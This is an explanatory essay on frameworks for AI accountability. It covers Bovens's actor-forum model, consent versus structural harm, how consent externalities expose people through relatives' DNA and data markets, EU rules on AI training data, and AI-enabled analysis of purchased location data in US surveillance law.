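# Individual Consent and Structural Harm as Frameworks for AI Accountability

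## What does it take to hold someone accountable for a harm caused by AI?

Individual consent and structural harm are two starting points for judging the companies and governments that build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Starting from consent means checking whether each person knew what would happen to her data, agreed to it, and can complain if somebody violated her rights. Starting from structural harm means examining who holds the data, who profits and who depends on whom. On this view, such an arrangement can do damage even if everybody in it agreed and nobody broke a rule.

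Law on data and technology mostly focuses on the individual. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha found in *Beyond the individual* (2021) that European Union law relied mainly on private people to challenge harmful uses of AI, and that they could usually do so only by showing a breach of their own rights or direct damage to their own interests. This works tolerably well when an AI system injures a particular person, but less well when it harms everyone a little or damages something people share, such as fair elections.

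### An actor, a forum and consequences

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that the word "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He was writing about the institutions of the European Union, and he proposed a narrower definition that an observer could check. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, which can be a person or an organisation, has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a boss or a journalist.

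The actor first tells the forum what it did and why. The forum then questions whether the information is complete and the conduct legitimate, and finally approves or condemns the conduct. Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include the threat of a penalty, since having to report and justify oneself matters in itself. Bovens includes it, because without it the actor is only volunteering information. He requires only that consequences be possible, and he defines them broadly enough to include both a fine and a ruined public image. Ombudsmen often get people redress without any formal power to punish.

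Much of what is called accountability does not meet this standard. An AI developer that publishes a long safety report on its new model is being transparent, but Bovens treats transparency as a precondition of accountability. The developer is accountable for what the report contains only if a particular body can question it about the report and act on the answers. In other cases, a body can question the company but the consequences are missing. Several European data protection authorities investigated and fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner et al., 2026) reports that Clearview has largely avoided paying by arguing that it is outside their jurisdiction because it is a US firm with no European representative or clients.

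Kun (2025) applies the scheme to AI in *Can AI be Accountable?*, using Magna Carta as a model. The 1215 charter had the English barons elect twenty-five of their number. Any four of these could take a complaint to the king and demand redress, backed by the barons' soldiers. Possible forums for AI developers include managers, outside auditors who publish their findings, and government regulators, while voters can judge the politicians who set AI policy. Kun doubts that market pressure or legal requirements are yet strong enough to make AI products reliably accountable.

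He also speaks at times of the AI itself as the agent that a forum questions and sanctions, which is risky if taken literally. Air Canada once answered a complaint about misleading advice from its chatbot by claiming that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions". If that argument had succeeded, no one in the relationship could have faced a consequence. Kun's more careful formulation, in which the forum questions a responsible party, the people who build or run the system, is the better one.

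Bovens was mapping public bodies whose forums mostly exist already. For AI the existence of a forum is often the very thing in dispute, so it helps to turn his definition into four questions that anyone proposing a way to govern the technology should be able to answer:

- What counts as a harm?
- Who may complain, and to which forum?
- Who must answer?
- What is the remedy?

Accountability does not strictly require harm, since a minister can give an account of a budget that went well. But people usually demand an account from an AI company only after a harm, and those who disagree about AI governance tend to disagree about harm before anything else.

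Police in Detroit relied on a faulty facial recognition match and wrongly accused a Black woman who was eight months pregnant. Most questions about accountability are easy to answer in this case. The harm is clear, she is the obvious person to complain, and familiar remedies exist, such as compensation or new police procedures. Only the question of who is responsible was difficult. Detroit's police chief blamed "poor investigative work" and not the technology, which makes the officers responsible but not the people who built, sold and chose the software.

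That trouble grows when more organisations are involved. Bovens calls it the problem of many hands, where so many people and committees contribute to an outcome that an outsider can't tell who did what. His simplest way around it is to treat the whole organisation as the actor and let it sort out blame internally. This helps less when the contributors work for different organisations. Workday, which sells software that screens job applicants, was sued over alleged discrimination by race, age and disability. It argued that its customers, the employers, made the hiring decisions. The court rejected the argument, but the alleged harm is spread across thousands of applicants and many employers, and the case was still unresolved when Pi and colleagues studied it.

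Researchers used Bovens's model to compare 43 disputes over harms caused by AI. People tended to win some remedy when they could document a harm and trace it to an identifiable decision. Diffuse harms, or harms that built up over time across several companies, were harder to contest. The researchers picked well-documented cases, many from the news, so their results don't show how often challenges to AI succeed in general. Still, the pattern fits Bovens's definition, since a forum can do little until someone can point to an actor and conduct that needs explaining.

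### Whose interest, and what cause

Smuha borrows her definition of harm from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. A harm is a wrongful setback to an interest, meaning anything a person or a society has a stake in. She counts the breach of a right as a setback even if nothing physical happens. Not every setback is wrongful. A shopkeeper who loses customers to a better shop across the road has suffered a setback, but most people would say that nobody has wronged him.

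She then sorts harms by whose interests are damaged. Suppose a facial recognition system makes more mistakes with people of colour. If this leads to discrimination against one of them, that person suffers an individual harm. Collective harm is just the sum of similar harms to everyone of colour whom the system scans, even if they are strangers to one another. Societal harm is different in kind. Everyone, including white people and people the system never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its members equally, and the system damages that interest too.

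Societal harm may also be just a sum of individual harms, taken over the whole population instead of only the people scanned. The category is still useful because the additional people have no claim of their own under laws built around individual rights, which makes societal harm hard to bring before a court. It also lets us ask whether a system does harm even after its errors are fixed. If engineers made the system recognise every face equally well, the discrimination would end, and with it Smuha's individual and collective harms. But the system would be better at finding anybody, and whether that injures a societal interest is a separate question that we can't settle by counting mistakes.

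Structural harm is a separate distinction from this sorting, because "societal" describes the interest harmed and "structural" describes the cause, which is the way positions, incentives and power are arranged. The standard example, from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, is Sandy, a single mother of two on the verge of homelessness. In the retelling in *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (2025), on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), the landlords and estate agents she dealt with all obeyed the law and treated her decently. Her trouble came from changing property use and the ordinary workings of a market, so she suffered an individual harm with a structural cause. Conversely, a societal harm can come from a firm one can name. Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data to profile voters and target them with political messages, and the interest at stake was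 the integrity of elections, which belongs to society at large.

In a chapter of Browne and McKeown's *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024), Jonathan Wolff considers how Sandy's harm can be wrongful if nobody wronged her. He separates structural harm from structural injustice and asks for an identifiable reason before calling a harm an injustice. Shoppers who move online may ruin thousands of high-street shops, and drivers who all take the quickest road produce a traffic jam that none of them wanted. Both groups cause harm through the combined effect of ordinary choices, but it is at least doubtful that either commits an injustice. In Sandy's case, the reason is the outcome: an affluent society has left someone without secure housing while other people profit from the same practices. A structural account of AI needs a reason of this sort, beyond showing that an effect is large and unwelcome.

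A structural cause also doesn't always mean that nobody is to blame. Maeve McKeown, in the same book, distinguishes harms that no one intended or could remedy from harms that powerful agents could remedy but don't, and from harms that they perpetuate because they benefit. Virginia Mantouvalou challenges the Sandy example itself, arguing that people in Sandy's position are often vulnerable because of specific legal rules that one can find and change. Both points matter for AI, where a handful of companies and governments make many of the decisions. Blaming the system can be accurate, but it can also be convenient for the people who designed it.

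Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) describes a plausible AI version of the problem in *Collective Societal Risks* (2026). According to the agency, many separate design choices, each lawful, can together shape what a whole population reads and how it behaves, in ways that are hard to attribute to a single company or violation. It argues that EU rules mostly fail to cover this because they focus on individual, measurable harm. It acknowledges exceptions, such as the EU's rules on targeted political advertising, and concedes that evidence of the effects on trade, its main concern, is still limited.

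### Four frameworks

Lawyers and philosophers have developed four main ways to explain what is wrong with a use of data or AI. The default in current law is consent backed by individual rights. A company may use your data if it informed you and you agreed, and you have rights over the data that you must invoke yourself. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation largely works this way, giving people rights to see, correct and erase their data, though it also places duties directly on companies.

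Contextual integrity is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of its setting. A patient's test results may properly go to her doctor, but sending them to her employer would usually break the norms of medicine.

Defenders of group privacy hold that groups have privacy interests of their own, including groups that exist only because an algorithm sorted people together. On this view, if a city sends extra patrols to a neighbourhood because software scored its residents as risky, it can wrong them as a group without identifying any one of them.

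Structural accounts begin with how data, money and power are distributed, and treat that distribution as potentially unjust in itself. The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, for example, argues that data connects people who share features, so one person's data helps a company target another.

These frameworks conflict over what counts as a harm. If every user of an app agreed to its terms with full understanding, a strict defender of consent would have no objection, while a structural critic may still see extensive harm. On other points, the frameworks address different questions. Nissenbaum's theory mainly identifies which flows of information are wrong, and one could accept all of it without knowing who should be able to sue. Group privacy bears most directly on who may complain. Individual rights answer all four questions, including by providing a working remedy, which is a large part of their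 appeal to lawyers. Structural accounts cover the widest range of harms but make it hardest to determine who must answer for them.

These approaches can therefore be combined. Cofone (2025), in *AI, Privacy, and the Politics of Accountability Part 1*, proposes that regulators penalise companies for system-wide bias while the individuals it harmed claim compensation in court. The same practice would then come before two forums, with different people entitled to complain and different remedies available in each.

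### Three harms that strain all four

Cases like Detroit don't separate the frameworks much, since almost any of them condemns a wrongful accusation. Three other harms do.

It isn't obvious who is harmed, or how, by a capacity to watch everyone, meaning a standing ability to find, link and interpret information about anybody in a population. While it sits unused, nobody is arrested or refused a loan because of it. The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom gives a reason to worry anyway. Rost (2026) explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that Pettit equates freedom with the absence of domination, and that a person is dominated when someone else has an unchecked power to interfere with her, even if the holder of that power is kind and never uses it.

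Another is a shift in power towards a few institutions. Customers might pick the best AI model, firms might build their business on it, and government offices might hand over one task after another because the software is cheaper and faster. Each step is voluntary and may benefit whoever takes it, but together they could give a few companies or agencies power that no one voted to give them and that would be very hard to take back.

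The last is a catastrophic risk imposed on everybody. On 12 November 2026 four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, asked a court in San Francisco to stop five companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, from developing or deploying new AI models. Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the groups cite the companies' own warnings to allege that they cannot prevent their creations from causing catastrophic harm. Rost mentions researchers who treat consent to such risks as collective. They argue that building superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, is an impermissible imposition unless humanity as a whole explicitly agrees to it.

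Catastrophic risk is also hard to fit into Bovens's scheme of accountability, because the actor explains its conduct after the fact, and a large enough catastrophe may leave no forum to listen. Bovens does leave some room for earlier scrutiny. Parliamentary committees (he cites Denmark's as a very active one) can make ministers justify their positions before they negotiate in Brussels, and a minister who fails to convince the committee may have to change position. A forum for catastrophic risk would need to work in roughly the same way, questioning AI developers before they build a model.

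## When does individual consent work, and why does it fail for data and AI?

Consent changes what other people may do to you. A surgeon who cuts you without asking commits an assault, but the same cut with your agreement is treatment. Philosophers often describe consent as waiving a claim. You have a claim that other people not cut you, photograph you undressed or walk into your home, and when you consent you give up that claim, usually for one person and one purpose.

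In Feinberg's terms, someone who consents to a setback can still suffer it but isn't wronged by it. A boxer who agreed to a fight may leave the ring with a broken nose, but his opponent hasn't wronged him. This makes consent attractive to people who write data rules. If everyone whose data a company uses has validly agreed, nobody has a complaint, and regulators don't have to decide what is good for anyone.

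For the waiver to be valid, a patient must know what the operation involves and what could go wrong, and she must be able to refuse without ruinous consequences. Her agreement to have her appendix removed doesn't allow the surgeon to take a kidney, and she can change her mind until the anaesthetic takes effect. The claim must also be hers to waive, so she can't consent to an operation on her neighbour. For the same reason, one person's agreement can't license an AI developer to expose everyone else to a risk of catastrophe.

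### What the law asks for

The GDPR defines consent in nearly the same terms. It must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in the Planet49 case (2019) that a box ticked in advance doesn't count as consent, and in a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority that a company's market dominance matters when judging whether users consented freely.

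Consent is only one of six grounds on which an organisation may use personal data under the GDPR. King and Meinhardt (2024), in *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era*, call consent the strictest of the six. The loosest is "legitimate interest", which lets a company use data for its own business purposes unless people's rights outweigh those purposes. King and Meinhardt trace this arrangement to the Fair Information Practices, a set of principles that American officials proposed in the early 1970s for computerised government records. The drafters assumed that the state needed to collect data about its citizens, and they wanted people to be able to find out about their records, correct them and prevent their use for other purposes. So modern data protection grew out of rules for handling data fairly after somebody had decided to collect it, and it has never rested on consent alone.

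The United States relies more on notice and consent, although it has no general privacy statute. *Expanding the paradigm* (Zeide, 2025) describes separate federal laws for health, financial and children's data, with the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, as the main authority for the rest. Outside those sectors, a company typically publishes a privacy policy and treats use of the service as agreement. The commission can punish companies for breaking their promises, which gives them a reason to promise little. American law also mostly permits companies to collect information that is already public. Clearview AI took billions of photographs from social media without the knowledge of the people in them.

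### Training AI without asking

AI developers train their models on enormous amounts of text and images from the web, much of it about people who have never dealt with the developers. Developers have no practical way to ask all those people for permission. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, acknowledged this in draft guidance in July 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Sidley (2026), the board thinks that consent will probably be unavailable for scraping, and that putting something online doesn't amount to agreeing to have it scraped.

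Developers therefore rely on legitimate interest. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a developer must have a legitimate interest, need the personal data to pursue it, and show that the interests and rights of the people concerned don't override it. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne accepted this approach when it refused a German consumer group's request to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta started a few days later (Wery, 2025, *A partir d’aujourd’hui, Meta entraîne son IA avec vos données publiques*).

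People keep a right to object, but they can't use it if they don't know about the scraping. The EDPB says that scraping often happens without people's knowledge, and a developer may skip individual notices if they would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. In the board's examples, as reported by Sidley, a developer that gathers twenty years of data about millions of people, without direct identifiers, can probably publish a general notice instead, but one that targets a closed group of 5,000 identifiable people over two years probably can't. So the people in the largest collections are the least likely to hear about them.

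EU governments want to write this practice into the GDPR. They announced their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a new Article 88bis would state that companies may process personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. The balancing test would remain, and people would have the right to object to all AI processing. Training sets could contain health data and other sensitive data only incidentally, and a company that found such data would have to delete it or at least keep it out of the model's outputs.

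The governments had opposed such a clause as recently as April, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The privacy campaign group noyb calls the new position a "digital expropriation" of Europeans, and argues in *AI* that the clause's safeguards mostly repeat duties that companies already have and that AI companies' interests would in effect win by default. The last claim seems too strong, since the balancing test survives, though regulators may find it harder to rule against a company when the law names its purpose as an acceptable one. The clause isn't law yet. In its report on the vote, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), the German news site netzpolitik.org expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027.

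Consent fails for three separate reasons: people don't read the terms, nobody can foresee what the data will later reveal, and other people's choices can expose you whatever you decide. These reasons determine whether requiring proper consent everywhere would help.

### Terms that nobody reads

In 2008 Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Faith Cranor estimated in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* that an American would need roughly 200 hours to read the policy of every website she visited in a year. A typical policy took about ten minutes, and the total time was worth around $3,500. The estimate predates most of the apps and connected devices that now come with policies of their own.

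In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 university students to join a fictitious social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy entirely, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service that required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Euronews (2026) reported that 37.6% of European internet users read privacy statements before sharing their data, but the experiment is a reason to doubt what people say about their own reading.

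This is the easiest of the three problems to fix. An AI assistant can read a policy in seconds, compare it with its user's preferences and flag the clause about the first-born child. Software could also refuse consent automatically. King and Meinhardt recommend technical systems and intermediaries that exercise people's data rights for them. The European Commission proposed something similar, partly to reduce what it called "consent fatigue" (quoted in White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Websites would have had to respect a browser signal, so that a person could set her preferences once and stop clicking on banners.

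Cornelißen reports that the Council deleted the browser signal. It kept two smaller improvements. Refusing must take one click, and after a visitor refuses, the site can't ask again for the same purpose for at least four months. The browser signal would have dealt directly with the reading problem, so its removal was a political choice and isn't evidence about whether consent can work.

Even a perfect assistant can't bargain, though. If a landlord requires everyone in a building to use an app, a tenant can learn exactly what the app does with her data and still have no acceptable way to refuse.

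### Uses that nobody can foresee

In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), the American legal scholar Daniel Solove describes the limits of "privacy self-management", his name for a system that gives people notices and choices and leaves them to protect their own privacy. He accepts that people are badly informed and decide carelessly, but argues that a careful, well-informed person would fail too. She deals with too many organisations to manage them one by one, and the harm often comes from combining pieces of data that were harmless when she disclosed them.

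Suppose a woman gives a supermarket her shopping history, a fitness app her pulse and a map service her location. She might reasonably agree to each request, but the combined data may show that she is pregnant before she has told anyone. To judge the first request properly, she would have to know what the other two companies will collect, who will buy the data and what analysts will be able to infer from it years later, and usually neither she nor the people asking for her consent know that.

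AI makes the prediction harder, because a model can infer things that nobody wrote down. Zeide describes a language model that learns from social media posts how different groups write, and can then guess a new user's age, ethnicity or income from her style. A person who consents to the use of her messages has no obvious way of knowing that she has also disclosed her income.

Assistants could partly fix this by warning people about inferences that researchers already know how to draw and by keeping track of what they have disclosed elsewhere. But they can't warn people about a buyer that doesn't exist yet or a technique that nobody has invented. Limits on later use would do more, because a regulator can apply them when the new use appears. Solove suggests that the law pay more attention to such limits, but he doesn't recommend abandoning consent, because forbidding uses of data that people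 would happily accept also denies them a choice. The dilemma in his title is that consent often fails to give people control, while the rules that could replace it may take more control away.

### When other people's consent exposes you

The first two problems concern what a person knows about her own disclosures. The third, consent externalities, concerns how one person's disclosures affect other people. In economics, an externality is an effect of a transaction on someone who took no part in it. A friend who shares her address book also shares your number, and a sister who shares her DNA also shares much of yours.

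Suppose that a share p of the population puts some kind of data into a database, and that you don't. Suppose also that any one of k other people would reveal you by taking part. Each of them stays out with probability 1 − p. The chance that all k stay out is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one of them exposes you is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 2% of people disclose and 150 people could reveal you, the chance that none of them discloses is 0.98^150, or about 5%, so you have about a 95% chance of being exposed. The table shows how quickly the risk grows.

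| Share who disclose (p) | 15 people could reveal you | 50 people | 150 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7% | 22% | 53% |
| 1% | 14% | 39% | 78% |
| 2% | 26% | 64% | 95% |

The formula doesn't include your own decision. Even if you understood every term, foresaw every inference and refused freely, your chance of exposure would stay the same. Better notices and assistants therefore can't solve this problem. They might even increase your exposure, since a well-informed cousin may decide that a DNA test is worth it for her.

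The calculation assumes that people decide independently, but families often decide together. If the 150 people belong to 30 households of five, and each household joins or stays out together, there are only 30 separate decisions and the chance of exposure falls to about 45%. The formula also treats p as the same for everyone, but consumer DNA databases contain mostly people of European ancestry, so other groups are less exposed for now.

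DNA is the case researchers have measured best. In April 2018, police in California arrested the "Golden State Killer", who had committed murders and rapes in the 1970s and 1980s. Investigators had uploaded DNA from a crime scene to GEDmatch, a free genealogy website, found distant cousins of the killer and worked through their family trees. In *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches* (2018), published a few months later, Yaniv Erlich and three colleagues examined how many other people could be found this way.

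Researchers used the records of 1.28 million customers of MyHeritage, a genealogy company. For people of European descent, about 60% of searches found a third cousin or closer relative. Third cousins share a pair of great-great-grandparents, so the researchers calculated that such a match leaves about 850 candidates on average. Knowing the person's sex, approximate location and age within five years reduces the list to 16 or 17, few enough for an investigator to check. The researchers used this method to identify a woman whose genome was in an anonymous research collection.

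They also predicted that a database covering 2% of a population would give more than 99% of that population a match at the third-cousin level. If couples have 2.5 children on average, a person has about 190 third cousins and 45 first and second cousins, so k is roughly 235 and the formula also gives a 99% chance of a match.

GEDmatch changed its rules in 2019 so that police could search only the profiles of users who had opted in. By that autumn, about 185,000 of its 1.3 million users had done so. A Florida judge then signed a warrant that let a detective search the whole database, including the profiles of users who hadn't opted in. In 2021, Maryland began requiring a judge's approval for such searches and restricted them to serious crimes. These rules protect people whether or not their cousins opted in.

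In 2023 hackers got into about 14,000 customer accounts at the DNA testing company 23andMe and reached information about 6.9 million people, because the site let customers see details of their genetic relatives. In 2025 the company went bankrupt and a court approved its sale, and about 1.9 million customers, some 15% of the total, asked it to delete their data. Deleting a customer's data protects her from some misuses, such as a buyer studying her genome, but does much less for her relatives. If a database covering 2% of a population loses 15% of its records, the chance of exposure in the example above falls only from 95% to 92%.

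Exposing someone isn't always harmful, and few people regret that his cousins' DNA identified the Golden State Killer. But his case shows why individual consent can't settle whether an exposure is acceptable. He never agreed to it, and if he had been able to refuse, police would not have caught him. Requiring consent from everyone a DNA sample reveals would also give each of more than two hundred relatives a veto over a person's right to learn about her own body. A family or tribe might consent as a group, but that raises the question of who may speak for it.

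### Why other people's sharing lowers your price

Consent externalities also affect the terms on which people agree. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu et al., 2022) models a platform that buys data from users who know or resemble each other, so each person's data improves the platform's guesses about the rest. A user asks for enough money to make up for what her own data adds to those guesses. The more the others have shared, the less hers adds, and the lower the price she will accept.

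A simplified version with two people shows the mechanism. Ana and Ben would each want €100 to reveal their income, and their incomes have a correlation of 0.9. Ben sells his data to a platform for €100. This removes 0.9², or 81%, of the platform's uncertainty about Ana's income, measured as variance. Her own data can now reveal only the remaining 19%, so she will sell for €19. She ends up €81 worse off than if neither had sold, and refusing to sell wouldn't help because Ben's sale has already caused that loss.

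If the platform earns €60 from each person's data, it takes in €120, pays Ana and Ben €119 and keeps €1. Ana and Ben have given up privacy they valued at €200. Both agreed freely and understood the deal. If each had expected the other to sell, both might have accepted €19.

Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that markets for personal data can produce too much sharing at prices that are too low, and that under some conditions closing the market would leave people better off. The users in their model know exactly what their data reveals, so the excess sharing doesn't come from a lack of information. Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem in the model and can make it worse. They propose a trusted intermediary that would remove from each person's data any information about people who chose not to share. The result is theoretical, and nobody has shown that real prices for data behave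 this way.

People's views on controlling their data may follow a related pattern. In *Perceived personal and societal data harms shape users' data control preferences*, Gagrčin, Toth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,889 young people from six EU countries. Respondents who saw greater harm to themselves from the use of their data wanted less individual control over it. Those who saw greater harm to society, especially to democracy, wanted more individual control and more regulation.

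The researchers interpret the first finding as resignation. People who think that companies already know everything about them may see little point in another privacy setting, much as Ana sees little point in holding out for €100. The survey shows an association but can't establish which way the cause runs, and perhaps people who had already given up on their settings notice more harm. If resignation is the explanation, though, the people who feel most harmed will do the least to protect themselves under a law that depends on individuals to do so. Gagrčin and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on consent could be counterproductive.

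### Where consent still works

Consent works much better for bodies, images and intimate life, where the claim belongs to one person, the use is easy to understand, and respecting that person's refusal usually prevents the harm. A woman who refuses to let someone make a sexual image of her doesn't need her relatives to refuse too. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, written for a European research project, the EU's 2026 changes to its AI law extend restrictions on intimate deepfakes made without the subject's consent and on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Consent decides whether a deepfake falls under the first restriction, but it is irrelevant to the second because a child can't give it.

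Consent rules can also change a company's whole system if enough people can sue over them. Illinois requires companies to get written permission before they collect the geometry of someone's face. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a class action under that law over its photo-tagging feature. Later in 2021, it announced that it would shut down the face recognition system behind the feature and delete more than a billion people's face templates. Many of those people had never lived in Illinois, so a few people's claims under a consent law can also protect people who have no claim themselves.

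AI training weakens this tool because it is hard to find out whose data went into a model. Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims* describes a newer lawsuit that accuses Meta of harvesting Facebook and Instagram users' facial data to train AI. Meta argues, among other things, that the people suing can't show it used their photos.

The best defence of consent is that it lets a person say no without having to prove harm. How well it works depends heavily on what happens when she does nothing. In 2021 Apple began to require iPhone apps to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and tracking stayed off unless the user agreed. So many people refused that Meta expected to lose about $10 billion in advertising revenue the following year. King and Meinhardt want the same default for data collection in general, with companies asking people to opt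 in instead of leaving them to opt out. Legitimate interest has the opposite default, so in practice an AI developer can process the data of people who have never heard of it.

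## Whom does a capacity to watch everyone harm?

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The restrictions barred the department from using Anthropic's Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute over surveillance was largely about data that Americans had nominally agreed to give away.

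Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Powerful AI, he wrote, can assemble this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale. Most people whose data is collected will never interest an intelligence analyst, so it isn't obvious that the collection hurts them.

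### From a weather app to a file on everyone

When someone installs a weather app, accepts its terms and lets it read her location, that location can reach a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal data. Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* describes two main routes. In the first, brokers pay app developers to include code that sends the brokers the phone's location, in some cases even while the app is closed. In the second, the app offers advertising space through an automated auction, which can send the phone's advertising ID (a code that identifies the device) and its coordinates to many possible buyers. The losing bidders can keep what they received.

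The user has consented to a forecast for her town. Whether she has consented to more depends on how much a clause she probably didn't read should count. She has no dealings with the companies that lost the auction.

Agencies then buy the data. The ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which includes the two civil liberties groups' brief in support of Anthropic, lists many such purchases. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Department, acknowledged in 2021 that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. Its analysts needed only internal approval to search the records. The company X-Mode sold military customers data from a weather app and from popular Muslim prayer and dating apps. Other parts of the Department bought records that can reveal which websites people visit.

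When a data broker sells personal data to a government agency, both consent to the sale, but nobody asks the person the data describes. The office that oversees the US intelligence agencies has described a legal theory under which the seller's consent is enough, at least if that person isn't present and objecting. A surgeon couldn't accept a neighbour's signature in place of the patient's, and people can't object to a sale they don't know about.

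Next, analysts link the records. Location data usually carries a device code instead of a name, but a phone's location at night is normally its owner's home. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and three colleagues studied the phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them. Linking produces the kind of combined record that Solove warned about. The woman with the weather app didn't agree to the linking, and no one in the chain had a reason to ask her.

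Someone still has to read the result, and until recently the labor this required protected most people. Suppose an analyst needs one working day to read and summarize one person's records. Covering 340 million US residents would keep about 1.4 million analysts busy for a year. If a language model instead processed 50,000 tokens (fragments of words) per person at $1 per million tokens, it would cost five cents per person, or $17 million for the whole country. These figures are illustrative, but even a cost a hundred times higher would fit easily into the Department's budget.

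Language models still make things up, so their cheap summaries may be wrong. But the models can combine location trails, browsing records and social media posts, which older software struggled to do because the formats differ so much.

The people in the records have no say at this step either. The Department needs agreement only from the company that supplies the model, which is how a contract with Anthropic came to matter to millions of people who had no part in it.

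It is hard to establish how far the government already uses AI to watch people. The ACLU and CDT report that border agents use a predictive program to analyse drivers' travel patterns and pick out "suspicious" vehicles to stop and search, but they concede that the public knows relatively little about the government's current use of AI tools.

### Why the Constitution looks at one search at a time

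The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Courts typically apply it when a single defendant asks a judge to exclude evidence. The judge decides whether officials searched that defendant and, if so, whether they had good enough grounds, which normally means a warrant.

Two cases from the 1970s made it easy to conclude that there had been no search. In *United States v. Miller* (1976) and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank records or the numbers they dial, because they voluntarily reveal both to a company. This rule, called the third-party doctrine, works like a crude form of notice and consent, in which telling your bank something means accepting that the bank may tell the police.

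The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained a suspect's phone location records from wireless carriers without a warrant. The Court held that getting seven days of such records was a search, because they revealed far more than a list of phone numbers would and the suspect hadn't really chosen to share them. A phone produces these records whenever it is on, and few people can manage without one.

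The U.S. Supreme Court extended this to a much shorter period in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, police obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to provide data on every phone within 150 metres of the building around that time. Google eventually gave them three names, including Okello Chatrie's. Six of the nine justices agreed that obtaining his data was a search, although it covered only two hours.

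Chatrie had switched on Location History, a Google service that recorded his phone's position about every two minutes, and the government argued that he had shared his movements voluntarily. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, rejected that argument. Google repeatedly prompted users to turn the service on and warned owners of Android phones that their devices wouldn't "work correctly" without it, but it didn't tell them how often it would record their location. Kagan concluded that people don't give up their constitutional protection by doing ordinary things on their phones. Her view of consent is more demanding than the one behind most privacy policies.

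The government also argued that two hours of movements reveal little. Kagan replied that the concern comes from the government's ability to pick the hours it wants from a record of all a person's movements. She called this a "virtual panopticon", after the prison design in which a guard can watch any cell. So the Court did consider the capacity to watch everyone, but only as a reason to treat each use of it as a search. The ruling applies when police obtain somebody's data, and it doesn't forbid anyone to build the database.

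Chatrie may gain nothing from the ruling. The justices left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid, and UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that the evidence will remain admissible either way because the police relied on the warrant in good faith. Google had moved Location History onto users' devices in July 2025 and says that it can no longer answer such warrants. Google's change removed a surveillance capacity, which the Court's judgment did not do.

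Both cases involved records that police compelled companies to hand over, and according to Resch no court has squarely decided whether buying data is also a search. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, argue that it makes little sense for constitutional protection to depend on whether the government paid. That seems right to me, though Laperruque works for CDT and signed its brief for Anthropic, so he isn't a neutral observer. The two also warn that secrecy makes particular purchases hard to discover and challenge, and would rather see Congress act.

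Even a ruling against government purchases of data would leave a gap, because *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* concern how the government gets data, not how it uses the data afterwards. Someone creates the profile of a person's life by linking and reading records the government already has, and there may then be no new search for a judge to examine.

### What "all lawful purposes" allows

This is why the word "lawful" was so contentious. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the Department in January to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept a similar term. Such a clause permits bulk analysis of bought data if that analysis is legal, or if officials believe it is.

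Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that the Department "has no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he called illegal. There are grounds to believe him, since Amodei himself wrote that, as far as Anthropic knew, the two restrictions hadn't been a barrier to the military's adoption of its models, so the company wasn't complaining that anyone had tried to break them.

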